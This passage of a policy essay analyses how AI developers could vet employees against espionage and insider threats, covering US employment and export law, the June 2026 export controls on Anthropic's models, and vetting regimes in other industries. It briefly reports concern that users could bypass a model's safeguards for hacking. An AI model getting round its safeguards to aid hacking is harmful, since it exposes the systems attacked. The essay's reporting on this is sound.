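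According to the EEOC, an employer also discriminates when it acts on a client's prejudice. In its dispute with Anthropic in March 2026, the Pentagon argued that the company's foreign workforce was a security risk. If an AI developer responded to such an argument by moving Chinese-born engineers off its best models, it would be liable unless a government security requirement obliged it to move them.

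The EEOC has become less likely to sue over neutral rules with unequal effects. Under its enforcement plan through 2029, it will focus on other cases, including those against employers that favor visa holders over American workers, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *EEOC’s 2026 National Enforcement Plan and Related Actions* (2026). AI developers still face legal risk because employees can bring unequal-effects claims themselves, naturalized engineers are American workers, and Congress has not changed Title VII. The law firm warns that blanket citizenship preferences may still create liability.

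California's Fair Employment and Housing Act covers employers with five or more employees. The state's regulations define national origin to include marriage to, or association with, people of a particular origin. A man born in Fresno could therefore sue in his own right for national origin discrimination if his employer denied him access because his wife's parents live in Wuhan. DOHA judges have both granted and denied clearances to applicants with Chinese in-laws, and none of those applicants could have brought such a claim against the judge.

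### Exceptions for government programs

All three discrimination laws make room for national security, but only where a government has imposed the requirement:

| Law | What it exempts | What an AI developer would need |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1324b | Citizenship rules that a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires, or that the Attorney General finds essential for doing business with a government | An outside rule or contract that requires the restriction |
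| Title VII, Section 703(g) | Refusing to hire, or firing, someone who does not meet a national security requirement that applies to the job or its premises under a program based on a federal statute or executive order | A federal security program that covers the job |
| California's Fair Employment and Housing Act | Decisions based on applicable US or California security regulations | A government security regulation that covers the job |

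An engineer who needs a clearance for a classified contract fits these exceptions. If DCSA denies her the clearance, the company can refuse her the job. The EEOC may not review the merits of the clearance decision, but it may examine whether officials handled the case in a discriminatory way, for instance by following the procedure for some groups and not others.

Her colleague works on a commercial model. If the company applies SEAD 4 to him word for word, he is still not in a federal security program. The statutes and executive orders behind the directive give authority to agencies, and a company does not acquire that authority by copying the text. Being more careful than an agency would not help the company either, because Section 703(g) depends on where the requirement came from.

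The national security exception is also narrower than Title VII's general ban. It covers refusing to hire and firing, while the ban extends to lesser measures, such as taking someone off a project. The EEOC is expected to rescind the part of the Code of Federal Regulations that contains its 1980 guidelines, which repeat the exception, but this would change little because the exception is in the statute.

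Title VII has another exception, for jobs in which a particular national origin is a genuine qualification "reasonably necessary" to the business. Courts read it narrowly. An AI developer would have to argue that hardly anyone of Chinese origin could do the job safely, and the employees of Chinese origin it already has would probably disprove that.

General Motors had to comply with export rules, under which some foreign employees need a license before they can see controlled technology. The Justice Department found that the company had required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport before they could start work, and had combined its export checks with its checks on the right to work. Permanent residents do not need an export license, so the export rules did not require the passport check and the exception in Section 1324b did not apply. In April 2023 the company agreed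 to pay $365,000 and to separate the two processes.

The sum was trivial for General Motors, but the mistake is easy to make. A compliance team worried about Chinese access to technology will tend to ask anyone with a Chinese passport extra questions. An AI developer has to start with what the export rules require for each person, and must not cite those rules to ask for anything more.

### Opinions and whistleblowers

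The First Amendment does not bind private employers, but most leading AI developers have their headquarters in California, where state law gives employees some similar protection. Section 1101 of the California Labor Code prohibits employers from adopting any policy that controls, or tends to control, their employees' political activities or affiliations. Section 1102 prohibits them from threatening dismissal to influence those activities. In 1979 the California Supreme Court held that this protection extends beyond party politics to people who promote a cause.

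Guideline A (allegiance) is therefore the riskiest of the three to copy in California, because its conditions include sympathy and association. If a developer closed its sensitive roles to anyone who has campaigned for all model weights to be public, it would be penalizing people's careers for supporting a political cause, which is very close to what Section 1101 prohibits. The company would be much safer acting on conduct, such as a threat against a colleague or an attempt to copy files.

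It seems unsettled whether California's Section 1101 protects membership in a foreign ruling party. Title VII still contains a 1964 clause that leaves employers free to reject members of the Communist Party of the United States. The clause does not cover the Chinese Communist Party, whose former members an AI developer is more likely to meet, and it does not override California law.

Whistleblower laws limit a company's power to remove people who report dangers. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It prohibits developers of the most capable models from retaliating against certain employees who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. These employees may report to the state Attorney General, a federal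 authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague with authority to investigate.

SB 53 protects only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The group is small, but many of its members probably hold sensitive roles, since it is hard to assess a dangerous model without access to it. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects employees more generally if they report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law.

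A security review can lead to a retaliation lawsuit if it comes soon after an employee reports a safety concern. Suppose an evaluator tells the Attorney General in March that her employer is about to release a dangerous model. In April the security team reopens her file and suspends her access because of a cousin in Tehran, whom she disclosed two years ago. Under SB 53, she has to show that her report contributed to the suspension. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have suspended her anyway. This would be easiest if it had written criteria, reviewed everyone in her role on the same schedule and suspended others with similar ties.

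None of this protects someone who publishes the weights. SB 53 covers reports to a short list of recipients that does not include journalists. Federal trade secret law protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but not people who post it online.

### Background reports and the right to read them

An AI developer that hires a firm to check its applicants must comply with the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, which covers background checks as well as credit reports. The developer must tell the applicant in a separate document that it will obtain a report, and get written permission. Before rejecting an applicant because of the report, the developer must provide a copy and a summary of the applicant's rights, including the right to dispute errors.

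Federal agencies can delay the notice under an exception that private employers can't use. The agency head must find in writing that the report is relevant to a national security investigation and that showing it to the subject beforehand would, for example, endanger someone or compromise classified information.

California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) adds duties for reports on a person's character, reputation and way of life. The employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, obtain written permission and let the person request a copy of the report. A person can claim $10,000 from a company that violates their rights under the act, even if the actual damage was smaller.

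Tom Lyons, the former CIA officer who testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026, argued that ICRAA in effect prevents companies from checking employees for foreign influence. He wrote that a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". He asked Congress to override the state law.

His concern is reasonable. Suppose a research institute paid for an applicant's summer in Hangzhou, and an investigator discovers that the institute is a front for an intelligence service. If the applicant works for that service and reads the report, the service learns that somebody has exposed the institute, and perhaps how. It will use a different front for its next recruit. An honest applicant could give away the same information just by complaining to a friend.

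But ICRAA does not prohibit these checks, and it covers less than Lyons's summary suggests. It mainly governs reports from outside firms, so a developer can do much of the work with its own investigators, although it generally has to share any public records it collects. An employer that orders a report because it suspects someone of wrongdoing does not have to notify the person or get their permission beforehand. The reporting firm can usually withhold the names of the people it spoke to.

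The law therefore obstructs vetting most when employers routinely screen people whom nobody suspects. These people also have the greatest need to see their reports, because nearly everyone flagged by a routine screen will be loyal. Mistaken identity is a serious risk with Chinese names. Thousands of people are called Zhang Wei, and a database that has dropped the Chinese characters may also merge names that are written differently in Chinese. An engineer who shares a name with a military researcher in Xi'an can clear up the confusion in five minutes if she sees the report, but otherwise she may never find out why she didn't get the job.

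Government investigators also make mistakes, and the clearance system relies on applicants to correct them. The mechanical engineer saw the two allegations about his parents-in-law, so he could reply that the couple no longer lived in China, and he won on both. Under the secrecy that Lyons wants for private checks, those allegations could have remained two more reasons to reject him.

A narrower change to ICRAA would serve Lyons's purpose better than overriding it. For checks on sensitive roles, California could let companies provide a summary that protects the source, as the government may in clearance cases. The engineer would learn that the company had linked her to an institute in Xi'an, but not how it knew about the institute. Just Security suggests instead that the government keep the sensitive information and give the developer only a recommendation. This would protect the sources,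 but an applicant can't correct a recommendation without knowing its basis.

Employees in California can also use the state's general privacy law to ask what personal information a large company holds about them. A developer that keeps files on its engineers' families should expect some engineers to ask to see those files.

### Deemed exports

Export law, by contrast, sometimes requires employers to treat foreign staff differently. Under the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces, a company makes a "deemed export" if it reveals controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. A foreign person is broadly anyone who is not a citizen, a permanent resident or a protected refugee or asylee. An engineer in San Francisco who shows a controlled chip design to a colleague who is an Indian citizen may therefore have made a deemed export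 to India.

The destination is the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Someone born in Beijing who has become a Canadian citizen therefore counts as Canadian, even if his parents and savings are still in Beijing. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for military technology, are stricter and also count former citizenships. Neither definition covers whether anyone could put pressure on him, which would matter most to a clearance adjudicator.

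Model weights are not clearly on the Commerce Department's list of controlled technology. A January 2025 rule would have added the weights of some advanced models, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May. Still, the Harvard Law Review essay concludes that giving an employee direct access to weights is probably a release of technology, but letting someone send prompts to a model probably is not. A model's answers can also be export-controlled. Just Security points out that an engineer who tests an unreleased model's knowledge of chemical or nuclear weapons may receive controlled information from the test.

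Defense contractors, chip makers and universities have long handled such problems with a technology control plan, a written procedure that determines who may access controlled technology and on what conditions. The Commerce Department looks for six elements in a plan:

- commitment from management
- physical security
- information security
- personnel screening
- training
- self-evaluation

An AI developer would have to adapt the part about information security. At an aerospace company, a log of who opened which file shows fairly well who has seen what. A model can generate controlled information that was never in a file, so Just Security recommends logging employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs. These logs would also help catch thieves of any nationality.

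If a foreign employee needs controlled technology, the company may have to apply for a license. Each application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials use to judge the risk that the technology will end up elsewhere. The employee can't do the controlled work while the application is pending. Exceptions let nationals of some partner countries work without a license, but there is no comparable exception for Chinese nationals, and the government's policy under the ITAR is to deny licenses for them. A developer may therefore have to keep a Chinese engineer out of certain weapons evaluations even if it knows and trusts her.

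### The test of substantive contacts

One part of the ITAR is much closer to the clearance guidelines. Section 126.18 was written for foreign companies and organizations that lawfully hold American military technology and employ people from third countries, such as a British manufacturer with a Vietnamese-born engineer. Under one option, the company must screen these employees for "substantive contacts" with certain restricted countries, including China. The contacts include:

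- regular travel to such a country
- recent or continuing contact with its agents, brokers or nationals
- continued demonstrated allegiance to it
- business relationships with people from there
- a home there
- a salary or other continuing payment from there

Nationality alone does not bar anyone, but someone with substantive contacts is presumed to pose a risk of diversion unless the State Department decides otherwise.

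The list covers much of the ground of Guidelines A, B and C in a few lines. Private companies already apply it without security clearances or government investigators, which is a great advantage, and an employee can answer most of the questions from memory. But it is cruder than the guidelines. It has no mitigating conditions, and "contact with nationals" could describe a weekly call to a grandmother, so an employer would have to decide for itself whether such contact matters.

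Just Security proposes that AI developers use this test for staff who work with unreleased models, and adapt SEAD 4 for the few who could move raw weights or disable safeguards. Matching scrutiny to the possible damage is sensible. But the regulation applies to organizations abroad, so it gives a developer in San Francisco no legal protection. If the developer adopts the test voluntarily, an engineer who fails it can sue under Title VII just as if the company had written the questions itself.

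### The export letters of June 2026

The government can impose a much blunter rule quickly, as it did in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9 and also gave selected customers Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. On June 12, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before it could give any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirmed that this included its own foreign employees.

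Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for all customers. After warnings from Amazon and other companies, the government worried that users could bypass Fable's safeguards and use it for hacking. Anthropic replied that it had seen evidence of only a narrow technique, which had turned up a few minor flaws that other public models could also find.

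Lawyers doubted that the letter was legal. The Commerce Department relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technology and on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but it applied the restriction to every foreign person, including Canadians. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A legal technology company with employees in Canada sued on June 23. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce bureau for export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the restriction and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

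The restriction on foreign staff ended in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick sent a letter allowing more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5 and exempting their foreign employees and Anthropic's from the license requirement. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the letter did not mention Fable 5. For the next four days, Anthropic's foreign employees could use Mythos 5, the stronger model, without a license but still needed one for Fable 5, which suggests that nobody had carefully considered how the rules affected them.

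On June 30 the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. In exchange, Anthropic promised to search for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and help write standards for later models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). None of the published commitments required Anthropic to vet employees, including those who had just lost access.

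For those employees, the letter had much the same effect as a clearance denial, except that nobody received individual reasons or a chance to reply. A British researcher with no tie to any hostile country lost access, as did a Chinese researcher whose brother works for the government in Beijing. A naturalized American with a brother in the same position was unaffected.

The controls applied to only two models and lasted less than three weeks, but they may affect recruitment for longer. A foreign researcher choosing between San Francisco and Toronto now has to consider that a letter could suddenly stop her work. Administration officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American AI developers from the most advanced models, until the industry objected, according to a report in The Information cited by Just Security.

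The episode also shows that careful vetting can expose an employer to more legal risk than blanket exclusion. While the letter was in force, Anthropic could exclude its foreign staff with little legal risk, because a government order required it and Section 1324b did not protect most of them. Asking every engineer about family, money and work abroad, and restricting only the few with serious ties to a hostile government, would have been fairer and would probably have protected the models better. But Anthropic would have been acting on its own authority, and any of those few could have sued.

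## Industries where the law lends vetting powers to private employers

Private nuclear power companies vet their engineers under a federal regulation, while AI developers do so on their own authority. The regulation applies even though most nuclear power staff hold no security clearance. The government gives nuclear power companies FBI records that most employers cannot get, and regulates how the companies use them.

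Pathogen laboratories, defense contractors and Australian infrastructure companies have comparable arrangements. They differ mainly in how much of the decision the government keeps:

| Model | Who investigates | Who decides | Government records | Review for the worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power plants | The operator | The operator | FBI criminal records | Independent review by the operator's own management |
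| US laboratories with dangerous pathogens | The FBI, and the laboratory for the most dangerous agents | A federal agency on eligibility, the laboratory on suitability | Criminal, immigration and terrorism records | Appeal to the government against a federal denial |
| US defense contractors | DCSA | The government | Criminal, financial, immigration and intelligence records | Hearing and appeal at DOHA |
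| Australian critical infrastructure | A government checking service, with the police and the security service | The company | Criminal, immigration and intelligence records | Tribunal review of an adverse security assessment |

### Nuclear power plants

The US rules in eCFR's *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* cover anyone who may enter a plant's protected areas without an escort, and anyone who could harm a plant's safety or security electronically, even remotely. An engineer who can disable an AI model's safeguards from a laptop has similar power.

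The operator needs the person's written consent before it starts vetting. It then verifies the person's identity, reviews three years of work history and a full credit history, and talks to references outside the family. A licensed psychologist or psychiatrist assesses the person. The company's reviewing official decides from all this whether the person is "trustworthy and reliable".

To check criminal records, the operator takes fingerprints and sends them to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors. The NRC passes them to the FBI and returns the results. Under the eCFR's *Requirements for criminal history records checks of individuals granted unescorted access*, the operator may not deny access solely because of an arrest that ended in an acquittal or dropped charges. It must show the person the FBI record before a final denial and allow at least ten days to start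 a challenge. It also may not use the record in a way that infringes First Amendment rights or discriminates by national origin. A private company that uses the government's records must therefore follow some of the constitutional limits that apply to the government.

A worker who loses access learns why, can submit more information and gets an "impartial and independent internal management review". On written request, the operator must also hand over the information behind its decision, though it can remove the names of sources. The worker has no access in the meantime. This process offers much less protection than a DOHA hearing, because nobody outside the company has to look at the case, but more than most employees of an AI developer could demand.

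Nuclear plant operators also have to share what they know about workers. If an engineer loses her access at one plant, then applies to another and signs a release, the first operator has to tell the second that she lost it. AI developers have no such duty. The drawback of sharing is that one bad decision can follow a worker through the whole industry.

The checks continue after hiring. Staff take yearly training in noticing and reporting worrying behavior, and a supervisor reviews each person annually. The operator rechecks criminal and credit records every five years, or every three for network administrators and others in critical jobs. Managers must re-approve the list of people who can enter each vital area at least every 31 days. An AI developer could adopt that last rule now for the list of people who can access its model weights, without new legislation.

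The regulation does not require operators to ask about relatives or money abroad, and it does not list a search of intelligence files. Its stated aim is to prevent sabotage rather than espionage. An AI developer under the same rules would learn about an applicant's arrest in Ohio, but not that the applicant has a client in Shenzhen who works for an intelligence service.

There is little evidence on how well the nuclear checks work. The NRC tightened them after the September 11, 2001 attacks, according to its *Access Authorization*. American plants have had very little sabotage, but they also have armed guards and backup safety systems, and few people may have wanted to attack one from the inside. Sharif Mobley, an American laborer, passed background checks and worked at several plants until 2008. Two years later, Yemen arrested him on suspicion of belonging to al-Qaeda. Nobody seems to have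 found that he harmed a plant, and he may have changed after he left, so the case is weak evidence either way.

### Pathogen laboratories

After letters containing anthrax bacteria killed five people in the autumn of 2001, Congress required anyone who works with certain dangerous pathogens and toxins to pass an FBI security risk assessment. The FBI looks for specific facts that disqualify a person by law, such as a serious conviction, illegal drug use or involvement with a terrorist group. The health or agriculture department then grants or refuses approval, which lasts for up to three years.

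For the most dangerous agents, the laboratory must also judge whether its own staff are suitable, before they get access and for as long as they have it. This division of labor is sensible because the FBI can check for convictions in other states, but colleagues are better placed to notice that someone has started shouting at people and working alone at night.

The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters came from Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's biodefense laboratory. He died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was a long-trusted insider with serious psychiatric problems, and a search for criminal convictions would have missed those problems.

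A suitability assessment would not necessarily have caught him. In 2009 a federal advisory board on biosecurity recommended against a national reliability program for these scientists, partly because there was little evidence that such programs identify dangerous people. The government still introduced the suitability rule three years later. An AI developer could reasonably copy the rule, but it would have little evidence that the rule works.

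### Defense contractors and Australian infrastructure

A defense contractor has the least say of the four. It chooses whom to sponsor, reports problems and runs its own program against insider threats, but it cannot clear anyone the government rejects. In return, the government uses its full range of records and takes responsibility for the result. Most of the people in Herbig's data who began spying after 1989 held a clearance when they started, but nobody knows how many potential spies the process kept out.

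In Australia, companies that run critical assets, including power networks and some data storage services, must identify their critical workers and make sure they are suitable. They can send a worker's details to AusCheck, a government service that checks the person's identity, criminal history and right to work, and asks ASIO, the domestic security service, for a security assessment.

The company receives the outcome and decides whether to give the worker access, but it never sees ASIO's files. A worker with an adverse assessment can normally ask a tribunal to review it. The tribunal can read the secret evidence and may hear it without the worker or their lawyer present.

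This is the only one of the four models that lets a private employer benefit from counterintelligence files and still make the decision itself, though in practice few companies would dare to ignore a warning from ASIO. The detailed rules for infrastructure companies date only from 2023, and no public study seems to have examined whether the checks have stopped anyone.

### What NSPM-11 has produced

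The US government has made AI developers an offer that could grow into an American AusCheck, but it is still very vague. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI and national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days, until October 3, to form partnerships with "willing" companies. The partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting". The memorandum does not explain what that assistance would be, and its terms give nobody a right to demand it.

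Two months after the deadline, no agency seems to have announced a vetting service. On December 8 the NSA said it was working with AI developers because foreign intelligence services were targeting "their models, research, and people", according to Lotz (2026) in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*. The statement did not mention vetting. A few days earlier, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three other companies had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and set standards for technical controls by the end of January. None of their five commitments covers staff vetting, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

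Some help may exist in private. Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details of the government's safety process with AI companies remained confidential in August. But engineers cannot appeal against a check they have not been told about.

AI developers are building their own security teams. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff. Former intelligence officers know which questions to ask, but they no longer have access to their agencies' files. Anthropic has also disclosed to investors that people have applied for jobs there under false identities. A nuclear operator has to confirm that an applicant's Social Security number belongs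 to the applicant and can compare fingerprints. Both checks would help AI developers detect false identities.

The NSA is also considering a much stricter measure that would require government clearances for sensitive research on breaking codes with AI, according to *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on a Reuters report. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have already paused such research at the agency's request. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal rules or who would enforce them.

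### Four routes to better information

An AI developer's staff can get clearances under existing law if they work on a classified contract. These employees get the most thorough checks and the strongest right to a hearing, and a developer that removes someone after a denial has a good defense against a discrimination claim. But the process is slow, and it excludes nearly all foreign citizens from the work. If the NSA's idea became a binding rule, a Canadian cryptographer could have to give up her research topic even if she had never seen a classified document.

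Just Security's proposal, in which the government sends the developer only a recommendation about access, is closer to the Australian model. If the FBI suspects that the engineer's secret client in Shenzhen is a front, it could advise the developer to keep the engineer away from the weights without revealing its sources. The government could also check staff of any nationality.

However, Title VII's national security exception probably would not cover a developer acting on advice it was free to ignore, because the exception applies to requirements. If the engineer sued, the developer might have to defend a decision without ever having learned the reasons for it.

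A statute could solve that problem. Congress could define the sensitive roles, require checks for them and give developers access to FBI criminal records, along with duties like those of nuclear operators. It could add a counterintelligence check for the few people who can copy model weights. California could authorize fingerprint checks without Congress if the US Attorney General approved the state law.

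A federal statute that imposes real duties looks unlikely soon. In September 2026 the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). A narrower law that only granted access to records might have a better chance.

Lyons wants Congress to give technology companies federal authority to check employees for foreign influence, and to override California's ICRAA and similar state laws. He also wants mandatory foreign influence checks at every federal contractor and grant recipient. This approach is weak because employers would gain the authority to investigate without access to the FBI's information. Lyons also proposes nothing to replace the employee's right to correct the report. The Just Security proposal would override less state law,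 and only for defined sensitive roles.

Lyons also makes a more promising proposal, under which the government would designate talent programs, front companies and other organizations as tools of economic espionage, and knowingly accepting money or other benefits from them would be a crime. Lyons stresses that this targets the payment, "not association, not membership, not speech". A developer could ask every employee about the same organizations and would have a clear reason to dismiss anyone on their payroll. Still, the law would have covered Linwei Ding's Chinese salary only if officials had designated the obscure private startup paying it in time.

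### Who would enforce a standard

Whichever route supplies the information, somebody has to check that developers use it properly. A RAND team studied seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts. In Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, the team describes four approaches for AI:

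| Approach | Who would enforce it | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory security standards | A new institute in the Commerce Department, created by Congress | High | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use | The program that approves cloud services for agencies, extended to AI | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium of companies and others | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
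| Voluntary collaboration | Nobody | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are the researchers' judgments, and they concern security as a whole rather than vetting. They still show what NSPM-11 lacks. RAND lists wider access to government vetting programs as an example of voluntary collaboration, the approach it rated lowest for security and compliance.

The nuclear model suits mandatory standards. Federal regulations in the eCFR require nuclear operators to have their whole access program audited about every two years, and a regulator that can punish operators backs up the audits. Under RAND's version for AI, the institute could inspect developers, test their defenses and suspend their operations. It could also check whether a company told rejected employees why they were rejected.

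Authorization for federal use resembles the defense contractor model in that a company accepts the rules to win government business. A developer that stopped selling to the government would no longer have to follow the rules, even if its models were the most valuable to steal.

An industry consortium could start soonest. It could require members to give reasons for their decisions, hold independent reviews and share past revocations, and it could remove members that didn't. But it would have no access to FBI files, so developers would get a fairer process with only slightly better information.

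### An administration in dispute with the company

NSPM-11 offers developers help with vetting, but it also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its policies. One such policy is that no company should be able to disable an AI system the military depends on. Observers largely took the termination clause as a response to the Pentagon's legal battle over AI, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. Anthropic could therefore need the government's help to vet its staff while the same government tries to stop buying from it.

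Government help with a developer's vetting can end abruptly. In June 2026, parts of the NSA lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). If the White House can cut off an intelligence agency's own access to a model, it can also stop that agency from helping to vet the people who build it. A hostile official could do more damage by staying involved in the vetting and warning the company against its best researchers without giving reasons.

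The nuclear model is best protected against this, because the operator decides and the government mostly passes on records the worker can check. The NRC's independence from the White House also helps, though less since President Trump dismissed one of its commissioners in 2025. In the pathogen model, the government can refuse approval, but only on grounds listed in law. In Australia, the company decides for itself, and a tribunal can correct the security service.

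Defense contractors are the most exposed to executive control over clearances. The government has argued in court that judges cannot review presidential orders to deny clearances, and a developer whose whole research staff needed clearances could quickly lose every one. Lyons's proposal leaves the decision with the company, but the executive branch would still make the designations.

### Secret evidence and nationality

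Nuclear workers can see nearly everything in their files because the files contain nothing classified. If Congress added counterintelligence checks to that model, it would also need a way to handle classified information. The pathogen law lets officials consider sensitive information without showing it to the scientist, who can later go to court. In contested clearance cases, the applicant gets a summary of the withheld information, and only the head of the department can rule against them.

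The Australian tribunal probably suits AI developers best. A company cannot test secret intelligence and the employee cannot respond to it, so someone with access to the file must be able to overrule the agency. DOHA's judges already decide whether relatives in China are a security risk. Congress could let them review recommendations about AI staff, including non-US citizens. Neither NSPM-11 nor Lyons's testimony includes a similar review.

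The models differ most in how they treat nationality. Defense contractors can obtain clearances almost exclusively for citizens. The pathogen law bars citizens of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents. An Iranian doctoral student without permanent residency therefore cannot qualify, however good her record is, while a Chinese student can. The nuclear rules exclude no nationality. They are not unfair to an engineer who arrived from Bangalore last year, but the check is weak because the FBI's records contain little about such a person.

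If officials can make recommendations without giving reasons, they can easily exclude people by nationality without anyone noticing. An official under pressure to keep Chinese citizens away from the best models could advise against all of them, and each recommendation would look like a judgment about one person. Just Security calls for judging people by their contacts and conduct instead. Lyons also warns against targeting Chinese people, who he says are often the first victims of their government's methods, and he wants to protect researchers who report coercion. The engineer whose parents had visitors in Chengdu would then have more reason to come forward.

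Officials may not act on their good intentions, and a developer that receives four warnings a year has too few to see a pattern. An outside auditor with results from every developer could compare how often the government advised against Chinese, Indian and Canadian staff in similar jobs. If the rates differed widely, the auditor could ask to see the files.

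## The three criteria rewritten for an AI developer

An outside auditor can compare a developer's decisions only if the developer has written criteria for making them. No leading AI developer seems to have published any. The security measures that developers describe publicly mostly limit access and reveal little about how a company decides whom to trust with the remaining access.

### What developers have published

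Anthropic describes its controls on employee access in more detail than most developers do. Its page of changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of powerful models, includes an October 2024 plan for several employee "clearance levels", which are unrelated to government clearances (Anthropic, 2026). Under the plan, nobody would have permanent, high-level access to the model weights. An employee who needed access would have to give a reason, confirm the request on a hardware device and get approval, and the access would be temporary. The company also planned to put fake model weights on its systems and watch for anyone who opened them.

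In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers covered by its next security standard, ASL-3. The earlier text had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for or under pressure from a state. The standard would not cover an engineer recruited by a foreign service, or one under pressure from a foreign state that has jailed their brother. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* says that when the company activated the standard later that month, it had more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers without state backing.

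The policy has since changed again. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi writes that the 2026 version requires protection against insider threats and recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders "up to and including the CEO".

Developers have a fair reason to keep some security details secret, but it is much weaker for vetting criteria than for technical defenses. The US government publishes SEAD 4 in full, and applicants who know what counts against them can report it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* is redacted in public, partly so that attackers do not learn too much about current protections. All full-time employees can read the complete version, so the redactions do not hide anything from a spy on the full-time staff. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers security risk management in about two pages, which leaves little room for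 staff vetting.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes several leading developers, based the recommendations in its *Issue Brief* on its members' practices. The brief advises companies to give people the least access they need, require two or more administrators for critical operations, log what users do and train staff to notice insider threats. It does not mention background checks.

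The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, commits its signatories to background checks on employees and contractors who could read or change unreleased model weights or the systems that control access to them. Signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But the code does not specify what the checks should cover or which findings should disqualify someone from access, so a company could satisfy the commitment by searching only for criminal convictions.

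### Vetting in five tiers

The most detailed private scheme comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants AI developers to be able to withstand the most capable state attackers by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though not necessarily with their employers' endorsement. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, sort every job at a developer into five sensitivity levels:

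| Level | Vetting | Main obligations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Disclosure form, with repeat screening every 18 months at level 1 | Confidentiality agreement and consent to monitoring |
| 3 | Disclosure form | Reporting foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Disclosure form, plus interviews with the employee and references | Giving notice of travel, and accepting that critical operations need two people |
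| 5, for custodians of the weights | As for level 4, with repeat screening every 13 months | Special rules for custodians, and restrictions after leaving the company |

Level 5 staff may enter the most protected areas only in pairs, and they have to escort everyone else. Screening is repeated far more often than the government's five-year questionnaire updates, which is sensible for a company whose staff and projects change every few months. The restrictions on staff who leave will be harder to enforce. California voids most noncompete agreements, so a developer there could hold a former custodian to secrecy but could not keep her from joining a competitor.

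The disclosure form is a "Private SF-86", modeled on the government's questionnaire, and the draft requires it at every level. Title VII makes that requirement hard to justify for jobs such as marketing. The task force does not seem to have settled on it. *Personnel Screening*, the SL5 Task Force's web draft of the same rule, does not mention the form. It offers a choice between the private five-level system and a partnership in which the government investigates and decides.

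Thiergart and colleagues admit that private vetting is "inherently limited" and may not be enough against the attacker they consider, an operation comparable to 1,000 people with a budget of up to $1 billion. The task force's *Open Questions* also include how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard, and whether a developer can lawfully monitor staff closely enough in California and Illinois. A developer in San Francisco with an international staff would face both problems from the start.

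The standard leaves the criteria for judging people's answers to a separate document. A form and an interview will show that an engineer has a sister in Moscow, but someone still has to decide whether that matters.

### Khawam and Schnabel's proposal

In July 2026, Khawam and Schnabel proposed tiered vetting in Just Security. Most employees would have only their immigration status and sanctions lists checked. People who work with unreleased models would be screened with the contacts test. The few who could move raw weights or disable safeguards would be assessed under the adapted SEAD 4 criteria, complete a detailed questionnaire and undergo continuous vetting.

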